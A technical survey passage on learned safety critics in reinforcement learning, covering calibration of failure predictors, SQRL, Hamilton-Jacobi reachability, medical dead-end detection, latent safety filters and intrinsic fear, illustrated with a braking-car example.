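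### Comparing the two targets on robots

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, tested both kinds of target on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their predictor f estimates, at each step of a run, the probability that the run will succeed. The final outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Monte Carlo version compares every estimate with the outcome, for example by minimising (fₜ − y)² at each step. The temporal-difference version minimises

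(fₜ − fₜ₊₁)² before the last step, and (fₜ − y)² at the last step

They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. The expected score is lowest when the prediction equals the average outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 or 0, is the probability of success. The best possible predictor is therefore the policy's value function, with success as the reward and no discount, so a method for learning values can also calibrate warnings.

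Switching a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to temporal-difference targets improved its Brier score in five of six comparisons on tasks it had not trained on. On a real Franka robot arm, the score improved from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of the Franka runs were failures, and always predicting a 50% chance of failure would have scored 0.25. The original network did worse than that, and the new one did modestly better.

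The same switch improved the network's ranking of failed runs as riskier than successful ones in only three of the six comparisons. A simpler network without a memory ranked runs worse in all six than it did with standard cross-entropy training. This may be because temporal-difference learning relies on the input containing everything relevant about the past.

Both versions learn about a particular robot in particular surroundings. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a predictor from a set of simulated tasks to a real WidowX arm, it ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

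### Careful and reckless drivers

Even a perfectly calibrated predictor estimates only how often failure follows a state under the policy that produced the data. Another policy may fail much more or much less often from the same state.

Suppose a careful driver always coasts at 20 m/s until the obstacle is 38 metres away, then brakes hard and stops with 4.7 metres to spare. The record contains no collisions, so the critic scores the state 40 metres from the obstacle as 0. That is correct for this driver, but a driver who coasts for four more steps can no longer avoid a crash. The record also contains no car travelling at 20 m/s only 30 metres from the obstacle. A network trained only on zeros will probably score that state near 0 too, although a collision is certain.

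A reckless driver who never brakes collides on every recorded trip, even from 100 metres away, which is three times the stopping distance. The critic scores the state at 100 metres as 0.61 with γ = 0.99, and as 1 with no discount. These scores are high because the data contain no attempts to stop.

The reckless driver's record also makes the critic's scores less useful for comparing actions. At 40 metres from the obstacle, braking should score much lower than coasting. But the critic's score for braking assumes that the driver brakes for one step and then coasts as usual, hitting the obstacle after about 21 steps instead of 20. Braking therefore scores 0.81 and coasting scores 0.82. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would block both actions, although continued braking would stop the car metres before the obstacle.

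Horizon labelling has the same problem, since its labels also record what one driver went on to do. Predicting the result of a planned sequence of actions removes part of the problem. The predictor in *ReAP* receives the robot's next several planned actions and estimates the risk at the end of them. For a car 40 metres from the obstacle, four steps of coasting and four steps of braking lead to very different states. But the score for each state still depends on how the recorded policy behaved from there.

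### SQRL

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their 2020 method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), partly to deal with this dependence. If a critic were trained on everything a learner had ever done, its data would include the random actions from the start of training. Even a cautious action would then look dangerous, because reckless ones followed it. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic itself restricts.

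Training has two phases. In pre-training, the robot practises an easier task somewhere that failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. The policy proposes actions, and a mask removes those with high scores:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε is the highest failure score the designer will accept. The method samples several actions, discards those above the threshold and picks from the rest, favouring those the original policy preferred. If all are above the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest score. During pre-training, it picks actions just below the threshold because these are the most informative about where danger begins. The critic learns mainly from recent runs of the masked policy, so its data reflect current behaviour.

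In the second phase, fine-tuning, the robot learns a harder task with the mask in place from the start. Training also penalises the policy when its own proposals score above ε, so it gradually learns to propose actions that the mask would allow.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation.** A point has to reach a goal despite random errors in its movements, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning.
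- **Walking.** A four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, and the same learning algorithm without a safety critic fell about three times as often.
- **Turning a cube.** A five-fingered hand practised quarter turns, then had to rotate the cube by an extra eighth of a turn. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method in the comparison, but learning without a critic eventually performed the task better.

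In the navigation task, the point took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went over the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues present the threshold as a way to adjust risk, but it also changes how far in advance the mask can respond to a failure. With their discount of 0.65 for this task, an inevitable fall scores above 0.05 up to six steps in advance, but above 0.2 only up to three.

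The paper's default settings for the other tasks were a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, which give a reach of six steps. That may be enough for a robot that topples quickly, but for the braking car it would mean blocking the coasting driver 12 metres from the obstacle, more than 20 metres too late.

The paper also proves that the masked policy's discounted probability of failure stays below ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that pre-training covered every state and action that comes up later, and that every non-failure state has an action that leads to another non-failure state. The braking car violates the last assumption just before contact, when even full braking can't prevent a collision. Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because with γ at 0.7, a collision that is sure to happen in 17 steps counts as a risk of 0.2%.

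The experiments depart from the theory in one respect. Srinivasan and colleagues computed the critic's target using a next action a′ drawn from the unmasked policy. Early in training, the critic scored most actions as dangerous, so the mask would have rejected nearly everything that earned a reward. The resulting scores therefore apply to a somewhat more reckless policy than the one the robot followed.

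### Correcting for a different policy

SQRL needs fresh data from each new version of the policy. If only old records are available, a learner can try to reweight them. In *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) use this approach to correct a value function v after training. They call v calibrated if

v(s) = E[R + γ v(s′) | v(s)]

so that among all the states with a score of 0.2, for example, the average target is also 0.2. Their method fits a curve that turns each old score into a corrected one, then repeats the fit several times, because the targets themselves contain scores.

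The records come from an old policy b, but the scores should describe a new policy π. Each record is therefore weighted in proportion to π(a|s)/b(a|s). If the old driver braked at 40 metres 10% of the time and the new one brakes there 90% of the time, each braking record counts nine times and each coasting record counts one-ninth. Van der Laan and Kallus combine these weights with a learned model of the expected target, and the average is correct if either the weights or the model is correct.

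This corrects the scale of the scores but can't add information they lack. If the original critic gives 0.3 to a car 30 metres from the obstacle and to one 40 metres away, both will get the same corrected score, although only the second can still stop. If the old driver never braked at 40 metres, there are no braking records to reweight, so the estimate depends entirely on the learned model's prediction of what braking would do.

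Even with a perfect correction, the critic's score would still describe one particular driver. If the new policy is also reckless, the correct undiscounted score at 100 metres is 1, even though any driver who braked could stop. To estimate whether a collision is avoidable, the critic must be trained on a target that assumes the best available action at every later step, whatever the recorded driver did.

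## Learning which states make failure unavoidable

Control theorists can calculate exactly which states make failure unavoidable for simple machines with known equations of motion. More recent work turns this calculation into a target that a network can learn from experience.

### Viability and reachability

The viability kernel is the largest set of non-failure states in which the controller always has an action that keeps the system inside the set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a hovering spaceship that has five possible heights, numbered from 1 at the top to 5 on the ground, where it crashes. Gravity is stronger near the ground. From heights 1, 2 and 3, the ship can stay aloft forever. At height 4 it hasn't crashed yet, but even full thrust can't prevent a crash. Height 3 is in the kernel even though the ship can never climb from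 there and only one of the three thrust settings avoids a crash.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the kernel from the equations of motion. It needs a margin l(s) that is negative in failed states and positive in all others. For the braking car, l is the distance to the obstacle, and it turns negative once the car passes the point of contact. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur from s onward if the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible. If V(s) is negative, the car will hit the obstacle no matter how it is driven.

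The method can also allow for disturbances by assuming the worst one at every moment. If the car's brakes might deliver anything from 3 to 6 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 33.3 metres to 66.7 metres.

Exact calculations usually cover the state space with a grid, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 points, and five variables need ten billion. A robot arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need 10²⁸ points.

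### The safety Bellman equation

The value obeys a recursion much like the one for ordinary returns:

V(s) = min( l(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The smallest margin from now on is either the current margin or the smallest margin after the best next action. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so good driving later can make up for a collision. A minimum never recovers.

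The car is 35 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. If it brakes for one step, it will be 33.03 metres away at 19.4 m/s. It needs another 31.36 metres to stop, so it will end 1.67 metres short of the obstacle. If it coasts for one step, it will be 33 metres away, still at 20 m/s, and full braking would then carry it 0.33 metres too far. V is the smaller of the current margin, 35 metres, and the better of these two results, 1.67 metres, so V is 1.67.

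For a car at distance d and speed v, the recursion gives

V = d − v²/12

which is zero at 33.3 metres for a speed of 20 m/s. This is the same boundary that the physics gave, and it doesn't depend on who was driving. At 100 metres, where an undiscounted critic trained on the reckless driver gives a collision probability of 1, V is a comfortable 66.7 metres.

One way to solve the equation is to start with V = l and apply the recursion repeatedly. After k rounds, V is the highest minimum margin the car can achieve over the next k steps. A car at 30 metres hits the obstacle after 2.28 seconds of full braking, so its value turns negative only in round 23. The value for a car just inside the 33.3-metre mark takes about 33 rounds to turn negative. The lag therefore determines how many rounds the calculation needs.

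A learner can run the same recursion on recorded transitions without knowing the equations of motion. It trains a network Q(s, a) towards min(l(s), max Q(s′, a′)), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The learner can combine one trip that includes braking at 20 m/s with another that includes braking at 10 m/s, so no single driver has to have stopped successfully. But the records must include braking at each relevant speed. Otherwise the network has to extrapolate the effect of braking, and the maximum may select a value that overestimates safety.

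### What the discount changes

The recursion does not have a unique solution once the car stops. A car parked 50 metres from the obstacle stays where it is, so its value must satisfy V = min(50, V). The correct answer is 50, but −10 also satisfies the equation. A learner that starts from a bad guess may never correct it.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by adding a discount:

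V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), maxₐ V(s′) )

For the parked car, 50 is now the only solution. More generally, each round multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so they all converge to the same answer. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction, and standard methods such as Q-learning rely on this property. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions where available, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

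But discounting also moves the boundary where V reaches zero. Hsu and colleagues interpret the discount as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. If the episode ends while the car is still 20 metres from the obstacle, the crash never happens, and this possibility raises the score. For the car at 20 m/s, the boundary depends on γ as follows.

| Discount γ | Distance at which V = 0 |
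|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.0 metres |
| 0.99 | 29.8 metres |
| 0.999 | 32.9 metres |
| 0.9999 | 33.3 metres |

All of these errors treat unsafe states as safe. For example, with γ at 0.99, a car at 31 metres gets a positive score although it is certain to crash.

A designer can compensate by requiring a score above some positive threshold. With γ at 0.99, that threshold has to be 3.6 metres for a car at 20 m/s, but only 0.5 metres at 10 m/s. If the designer uses 3.6 metres at every speed, the slower car has to start braking 11.4 metres from the obstacle, although it needs only 8.3 metres to stop.

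Hsu and colleagues also gave the controller a target, which reversed the direction of the error. In a reach-avoid problem, the controller must reach a target without failing on the way, which also rules out robots that stay safe by never moving. An episode that ends early now counts against the controller because it has not yet reached the target. If the car's target is to stop before the obstacle, discounting makes the score too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted safe region always lies inside the true one and approaches it as γ nears 1. The proof applies to the exact solution, which a neural network only approximates, so they treat the network's output as untrusted and have a supervisor check it by predicting ahead.

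*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest margin with a running cost that accumulates along the path. It proves that the sign of the resulting value identifies exactly the states from which a system can reach a given set. It tests the method on one classical benchmark.

### Learning from a yes-or-no label

This assumes a margin in metres, but a bumper sensor provides only l = 1 before contact and l = −1 at contact. With these labels, the discounted recursion gives a value of 1 to every state from which the car can stop, and 1 − 2γⁿ to a state from which it can delay contact for at most n steps but not avoid it.

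With γ = 0.9, a car just inside the 33.3-metre mark gets a value of 0.94, which a network could easily confuse with 1. The value turns negative only in the last six steps before contact, or within 10.9 metres at 20 m/s. With γ = 0.99, the same car gets −0.43, and the boundary is in the right place because this car's lag never exceeds about 33 steps.

But even a well-chosen discount can't restore the information about near misses. A driver who brakes at 34 metres stops with 0.7 metres to spare. A learner given the margin in metres records 0.7 and can infer that the edge is close, but one given a yes-or-no label records 1, as it would for a car that stopped 300 metres away. With the yes-or-no label, the value stays at 1 up to the edge and then falls to −0.43, so the learner has to cross the edge and crash to find it.

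Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount altogether and learn a function b that is 1 if failure is unavoidable after an action and 0 if not:

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) minₐ′ b(s′, a′)

Here i(s) is the failure signal. Without a discount, the parked-car problem recurs in an extreme form, because a critic that rates failure as unavoidable in every state, including that of a parked car, satisfies the equation perfectly.

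For deterministic systems with a finite set of actions, Castellano and colleagues prove that this is the only useless solution. Any other solution marks as safe a region where the controller can avoid failure forever and which the system can't enter from outside. An exact solution can therefore mark some safe states as unsafe, but it never marks an unsafe state as safe. The bar on entry also limits which safe states it can mark as unsafe. If the critic marks a car at rest one metre from the obstacle as safe, it must also mark as safe every state from which the car can come to rest there.

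Their learner avoids the useless solution by starting with some state-action pairs known to be safe. It tries only actions that it currently classifies as safe, uses the equation to label the recorded transitions, and retrains the network until its labels are consistent.

The test task was to keep a pendulum from falling past the horizontal, using five possible torques and a small set of known safe examples near the upright position. Over five runs, the method caused fewer failures during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues, even though that method received the actual angle to the horizontal as its margin. After training, nearly all of the new method's episodes were safe. The discounted critic matched this only with high thresholds, which left the controller fewer actions to choose from. The pendulum's state consists of only an angle and a speed, and the known safe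 examples gave the new method a head start. The theorem also requires the equation to hold in every state, but training can check it only on recorded transitions.

### Counting the safe actions that remain

Heim and colleagues derived a graded warning from a yes-or-no signal. Their safety measure is the quantity of actions in a state that keep the system inside the viability kernel. In the spaceship example, it is 1 at height 3, where only one setting avoids a crash, and 0 at height 4.

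Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and can choose any deceleration from 0 to 6 m/s² for the next step. At 36 metres, every choice keeps the car recoverable. At 35 metres, 84% of the range does, and at 34 metres, only 34% does. At 33.3 metres, the driver has to brake at the full 6 m/s². The share of choices that keep the car recoverable shrinks as it nears the point where failure becomes unavoidable, so a learner can anticipate that point without crossing it.

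The measure isn't known in advance, so the learner estimates it with a method similar to temporal-difference learning. After a failure, it records 0 for the action it took. Otherwise it records its current estimate of the measure in the next state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each point, estimates the measure for actions the learner has not tried. The learner then tries the action with the most uncertain estimate among those the model predicts are likely to be safe.

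In simulations of a continuous version of the spaceship, the learned boundary came close to the true one after 250 samples, 8% of which (about 20) were failures. A running robot, modelled as a mass on a springy leg, found most of its viable region in 500 samples, again with 8% failures. The robot learned the boundary with few or no failures where the measure shrank gradually. At one edge, the measure dropped abruptly, and the robot learned mostly from failures there.

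Both systems have one state variable and one action. The convergence proof for unviable states requires unlimited random sampling, so it does not cover safety during training. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small and medium-sized legged robots.

### Dead-ends in intensive care

For a patient, the same treatment can have different results, so the question becomes one of probability: what is the lowest chance of death that any later course of treatment can achieve? The method in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, called dead-end discovery, obtains this with ordinary Q-learning. The reward is −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, there is no discount, and the target assumes the best available treatment from then on. The optimal value then satisfies

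−Q(s, a) = P + F + M

where P is the probability that treatment a leads to a dead-end, F is the probability that it leads immediately to death, and M is the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck despite the best care. If these are 10%, 5% and 15%, then Q is −0.3, and no later treatment can bring the risk below 30%. In a dead-end, Q is −1 for every treatment.

The method also gives a rule for choosing treatments:

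π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

A treatment with at least an 80% risk of death can make up at most 20% of choices. The rule works without a list of dead-ends, but it is loose. It allows a treatment with a 30% risk to make up 70% of choices even if another treatment carries no risk. It can also be impossible to follow. If a patient has only two options and each carries a 60% risk, each can make up at most 40% of choices, so the two can't add up to 100%.

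Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied the method to hospital records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments, combining five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Because deaths were rare, they added two extra examples of a final step before death to every training batch of 62.

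They also trained a second network with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so its value estimates the greatest possible chance of survival. If every stay ends in either death or recovery, the exact recovery value is 1 higher than the exact death value (0.7 against −0.3, for example), and one network would be enough. In practice both estimates contain errors, so the second network serves as a check on the first. A red flag required a score below −0.25 from the death network and below 0.75 from the recovery network. A yellow flag used thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85.

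On held-out patients, the red thresholds flagged more than 12% of the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. They also flagged 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Red flags lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of non-survivors and 0.5% of survivors. The test group had 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors, so these shares are about 92 and 13 patients. Patients with a red flag that lasted this long usually died, but most patients who died never had one that lasted this long.

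The team then looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. Average scores began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, and the treatments patients received scored worse than the best five of the 25. The paper concludes that better treatments were available.

These results show that the scores predict death, but not that death was unavoidable. A red flag corresponds to a minimum risk of about 25%, not 100%. The researchers also scored each state by its median treatment instead of its best one, to limit the influence of extreme errors. A patient can therefore get a red flag even when 12 of the 25 treatments look safe, whereas a dead-end by definition has no safe treatment.

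The records can't show what an untried treatment would have done. If doctors nearly always gave a certain kind of patient strong drugs, the score for weak ones is extrapolated. Doctors also give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so if they saw signs of decline that the 44 measurements missed, the drugs will look harmful. The paper argues against this explanation by noting that survivors and non-survivors had similar scores before the first flag, but similar averages in the recorded data can't rule out unrecorded differences.

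The dataset also counts a non-surviving patient's last record as death even when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to end. The paper cites notes about moving a patient to comfort care as evidence of dead-ends. Such notes show that the doctors had lost hope, and a network trained on these patients' outcomes could learn to predict the decision to stop treatment. No clinician reviewed the flagged treatments, and the researchers did not test the method at another hospital. They warn against reading a red flag as a true dead-end.

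### Reachability in a learned world model

A robot can't practise on recorded data alone if the data omits actions it needs, but it can learn a simulator from the data and practise in the simulator. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this with a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's camera will see next. It aims to prevent failures such as spilling the contents of a bag, where nobody can specify a safety margin in metres.

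The method has three components. An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers (544 in one experiment) called the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state after a given action. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled as failures or not, marks the failed region of the latent space. A learner then solves the discounted safety Bellman equation by trying out actions in the world model's predictions, which gives a value V and a fallback policy that takes the action with the highest value. The solution is only approximate because 544 dimensions are far too many for a grid.

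During operation, the resulting latent safety filter predicts the state that would follow each proposed action. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Any controller can propose the actions, including a person with a joystick. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method so that a user can change what counts as a failure while the robot is running.

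Imagined crashes cause no real damage, so the method needs much less exposure to real crashes than trial and error would. The real data must still include enough failures to train the classifier and enough dangerous movement to train the dynamics network.

### Errors outside the training data

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model that mispredicts a failure missing from its training data. A simulated car must avoid two regions, but the training images never show it entering one of them. When the car's path leads into that region, the car disappears and reappears somewhere safe in the model's prediction, so the safety filter approves the path.

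The maximum in the safety Bellman equation makes such errors more dangerous because it selects the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model is wrong about ten actions and overestimates only one, the learner relies on that one to avoid failure. Underestimating an action by the same amount often has no effect, because another action scores higher.

Seo and colleagues respond by treating unfamiliar predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree:

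u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Here the entropy H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the outcome is random but familiar, so the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident about a different outcome, u is large. The new margin is the smaller of the classifier's margin and κ(ε − u), where κ is a scaling constant, so it turns negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε. Because this margin enters the Bellman equation, the filter steers away early from states that would lead to unfamiliar ones, just as it does from known failures.

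The team sets ε with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose a threshold that a specified share of similar data will fall below. If that share is 95%, for instance, at least 95% of familiar transitions pass. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar transitions the filter catches, because by definition the team has no examples of them to calibrate on. Several networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

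They tested the filter on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a real Franka robot arm. In one task, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga, where most of the ways the tower can fall never appear in the training data. They report that the filter detected risks in advance and proposed backup actions that kept the system in situations similar to those in its training data.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter's caution while the robot is running. It compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes and uses the errors to set the size of a region around each predicted state. The filter acts on the lowest value in that region, so it becomes more cautious when the model has recently been wrong. This suits gradual changes, such as a load that shifts in the gripper. But the region grows only after an error, which is too late if the robot's first bad prediction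 causes it to knock over a tower.

Making a filter more cautious can't make up for information missing from the latent state. Suppose an encoder keeps a car's distance from an obstacle but loses its speed. A car 30 metres away then gets the same latent state at 5 m/s, when it needs 2.1 metres to stop, as at 20 m/s, when it can't stop in time. Any filter using that state has to accept both or block both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines how filters calibrated to rarely accept a failure also block safe actions. It compares filters that add a safety classifier to a finished world model, filters that use safety labels while training the world model, and filters that train a separate encoder on the labels alone. A classifier added afterwards can use only the information the world model kept. In the other two designs, the safety labels influence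 what the encoder keeps, but only for kinds of failure already recorded.

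## Controllers that avoid predicted failures, and why they forget

A risk estimate prevents accidents only if it changes what the controller does. Once it does, the controller has fewer accidents, so its training data contain fewer examples of them. A network that keeps learning from those data can lose the estimate that helped the controller avoid accidents.

### Four ways to use a risk estimate

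A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward, cap the failure rate, reject risky actions one at a time, or hand control to a second policy. A wrong estimate affects each method differently.

With a penalty, the learner receives r − λF(s) instead of the reward r, where F(s) is the estimated risk in state s and λ sets how heavily that risk is penalized. If a shortcut gives a reward of 1 and λ is 10, the controller takes the shortcut whenever its estimated risk is below 10%. If the estimate is too low, the controller can take a dangerous shortcut, because only the penalty discourages it.

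An estimate that is too high everywhere can also cause accidents. The controller is then penalized for every step it survives, and it can avoid further penalties by failing early. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in a simulated street where stepping into the road ends the episode. Episodes lasted 115 steps on average without a penalty, and 61 with a penalty that compared single camera images with remembered dangers and never fell to zero.

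A constraint saves the designer from choosing λ by hand. The designer sets a limit χ on the failure probability C, and the learner solves

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of R − λ(C − χ)

where R is the average return. In practice, the learner alternates between improving the policy and adding η(C − χ) to λ, where η is a small step size. This λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the failure rate is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. With η at 0.04, a controller that fails on 8% of trips against a limit of 5% raises λ by only 0.0012 per update. It can therefore break the limit for a long time before λ catches up.

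The learner also has to estimate C, which is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trips and the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A batch of 100 trips has a 90% chance of containing no failure, and each such batch lowers λ even though the controller fails ten times as often as the limit allows. A critic can estimate C with less noise, but if its estimate is too low, λ may stay at zero while the accidents continue. If the estimate is so high that no policy seems to meet the limit, λ keeps growing until the task reward hardly matters.

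Rejecting risky actions, as the mask in SQRL does, works immediately because the policy doesn't have to change first. However, searching for a low score tends to find actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, just as the maximum in the safety Bellman equation tends to select overestimates of safety. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 20%, and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 100 actions, there is a 90% chance that at least one will score below 10%. Overestimating every action's risk by the same amount does less harm, because the controller can still choose the action with the lowest score.

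In Recovery RL, a second learned policy takes over when the estimated risk passes a threshold. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a planner instead. A person first labels dangerous states, and several networks learn to reproduce the labels. Before each action, the controller simulates a few steps of its current policy using learned models of the environment. If the predicted risk at any step is too high, the planner searches for a safer sequence of actions, carries out the first one and checks again.

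The controller has to switch to the recovery policy while recovery is still possible. For a car coasting at 20 m/s, a 10-step look-ahead is too short. A 20-step look-ahead raises the alarm 40 metres from the obstacle, and full braking then stops the car 6.7 metres before it. A false alarm usually only delays the task, provided the recovery policy is safe in the state where it takes over.

### How a controller forgets its failures

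Many learners train on a replay buffer, a store of recorded steps that often keeps only the most recent ones. If such a buffer holds 100,000 steps and an untrained car crashes every 200 steps, the full buffer contains 500 crashes. Once the car has learned to brake and driven 100,000 steps without a crash, the buffer contains no crashes.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so each update on safe driving can also change its scores for dangerous states that no longer appear in the data. This wouldn't happen if the learner kept its scores in a table. With a network, coasting at 34 metres may eventually score better than braking. The car then crashes, learns to brake again, and in time forgets again. Lipton and colleagues named this problem after Sisyphus, who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill.

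Keeping every recorded step only slows the forgetting. If a buffer contains 1,000 crashes among a billion steps, about one in 31,000 batches of 32 steps includes a crash. A larger penalty doesn't help once the crashes have left the buffer, because the learner no longer trains on steps that carry the penalty.

Some of the change in a critic's scores is correct, because a driver who now always brakes at 38 metres is at less risk at 40 metres. But the new data contain nothing to keep the score high at 30 metres and 20 m/s, where a crash is still certain.

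### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' method, intrinsic fear, protects the memory of failures with a separate network called the fear model. The main controller is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Training works as follows:

1. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the learner puts the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. The number k is the fear radius. If the episode was shorter than k steps, all its states go in the danger buffer.
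2. After every step, the fear model trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, with the label 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
3. The DQN trains towards the target r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where F(s′) is the fear model's output for the next state. If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ.
4. The learner raises λ gradually from zero to its full value, which Lipton and colleagues found made training more stable.

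Catastrophes are rare enough that the learner can keep every danger state. Even after a million safe steps, half of each fear-model batch comes from the danger buffer.

However, the danger buffer also preserves the mistakes of old policies. Suppose k is 20 and the buffer contains crashes by a driver who coasted into the obstacle at 20 m/s. The state at 40 metres then makes up one-twentieth of the danger buffer. A careful driver who starts at 100 metres and brakes at 38 passes through the same state once in about 64 steps. If the safe buffer contains only such trips, the fear model should give the state a score of

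(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/64) ≈ 0.76

although the careful driver never crashes. More careful trips won't lower this score, because half of every batch still comes from the danger buffer.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much such caution can reduce reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that the best policy is in the danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time. The penalties therefore lower this policy's average reward by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalties must score at least as well as this penalized average, and removing the penalties cannot lower its score. Its true average reward is therefore at most λε below the best possible.

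With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ at 40, the bound is informative only if the best policy spends less than one step in 40 in the danger zone, because the loss can't exceed 1. The theorem limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes the learner will have.

A second theorem shows that the effect of errors in the fear model shrinks as the number of training samples grows. It assumes that the samples come from the states the final policy visits. But danger states mostly come from earlier policies, and the paper's appendix adds an error term for the change between successive policies.

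### Tests in simple problems and games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show forgetting in its simplest form. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at each step, plus random noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases with height, but going past either end is fatal. A good player would move right when below some height and left when above it.

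An ordinary DQN quickly learned to do this. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right and kept dying periodically. The reward probably contributed, because in data from safe play, moving right always leads to a higher reward. With a fear radius of 5 and λ at 40, every controller with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 attempts.

In Cart-Pole, a version of the textbook's pole-balancing task, a short fear radius gave unreliable results. Some training runs survived for millions of steps, while others had many catastrophes. On the bad runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves before a catastrophe, too late for the controller to recover. On the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, which Lipton and colleagues suspect helped the controller learn. They settled on a radius of 20.

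They also tried showing the ordinary DQN its catastrophic states more often, without a fear model, and found no improvement, probably because of the lag. Replaying the moment of failure teaches the network that the final state is bad, but the network still has to pass this information back through earlier states that may have disappeared from its data.

Intrinsic fear had mixed results on safety in the three Atari games. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and set the fear radius to 5 and λ to 0.5. In Asteroids, where a ship must avoid rocks while shooting them, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced catastrophes. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the version with intrinsic fear improved rapidly.

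In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score rose but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the controller may have learned to trade lives for points. This trade is worthwhile whenever the reward exceeds the penalty, even if the fear model predicts danger correctly. Remembering failures is therefore not enough to prevent them if λ is too small.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

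*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* combines a learned multiplier with the rejection of risky actions, and trains its critic to overestimate risk. The critic minimises

½(Q(s, a) − target)² + α(Q̄_recorded − Q̄_policy)

The first term is the usual temporal-difference error. In the second, Q̄_recorded is the average score of the actions in the replay buffer, and Q̄_policy is the average score of the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimising the difference raises the scores of actions the policy favours but has rarely tried. If the policy's choices match the recorded ones, the two averages cancel.

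This counteracts the tendency to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The controller draws up to 100 actions in search of one with a score below the threshold

(1 − γ)(χ − the failure rate in the previous round)

and takes the lowest-scoring one if none passes. With γ at 0.99, a limit of 5% and a recent failure rate of 3%, the threshold is only 0.0002. If the recent failure rate exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative and no action can pass, so the controller always takes the least risky action it can find.

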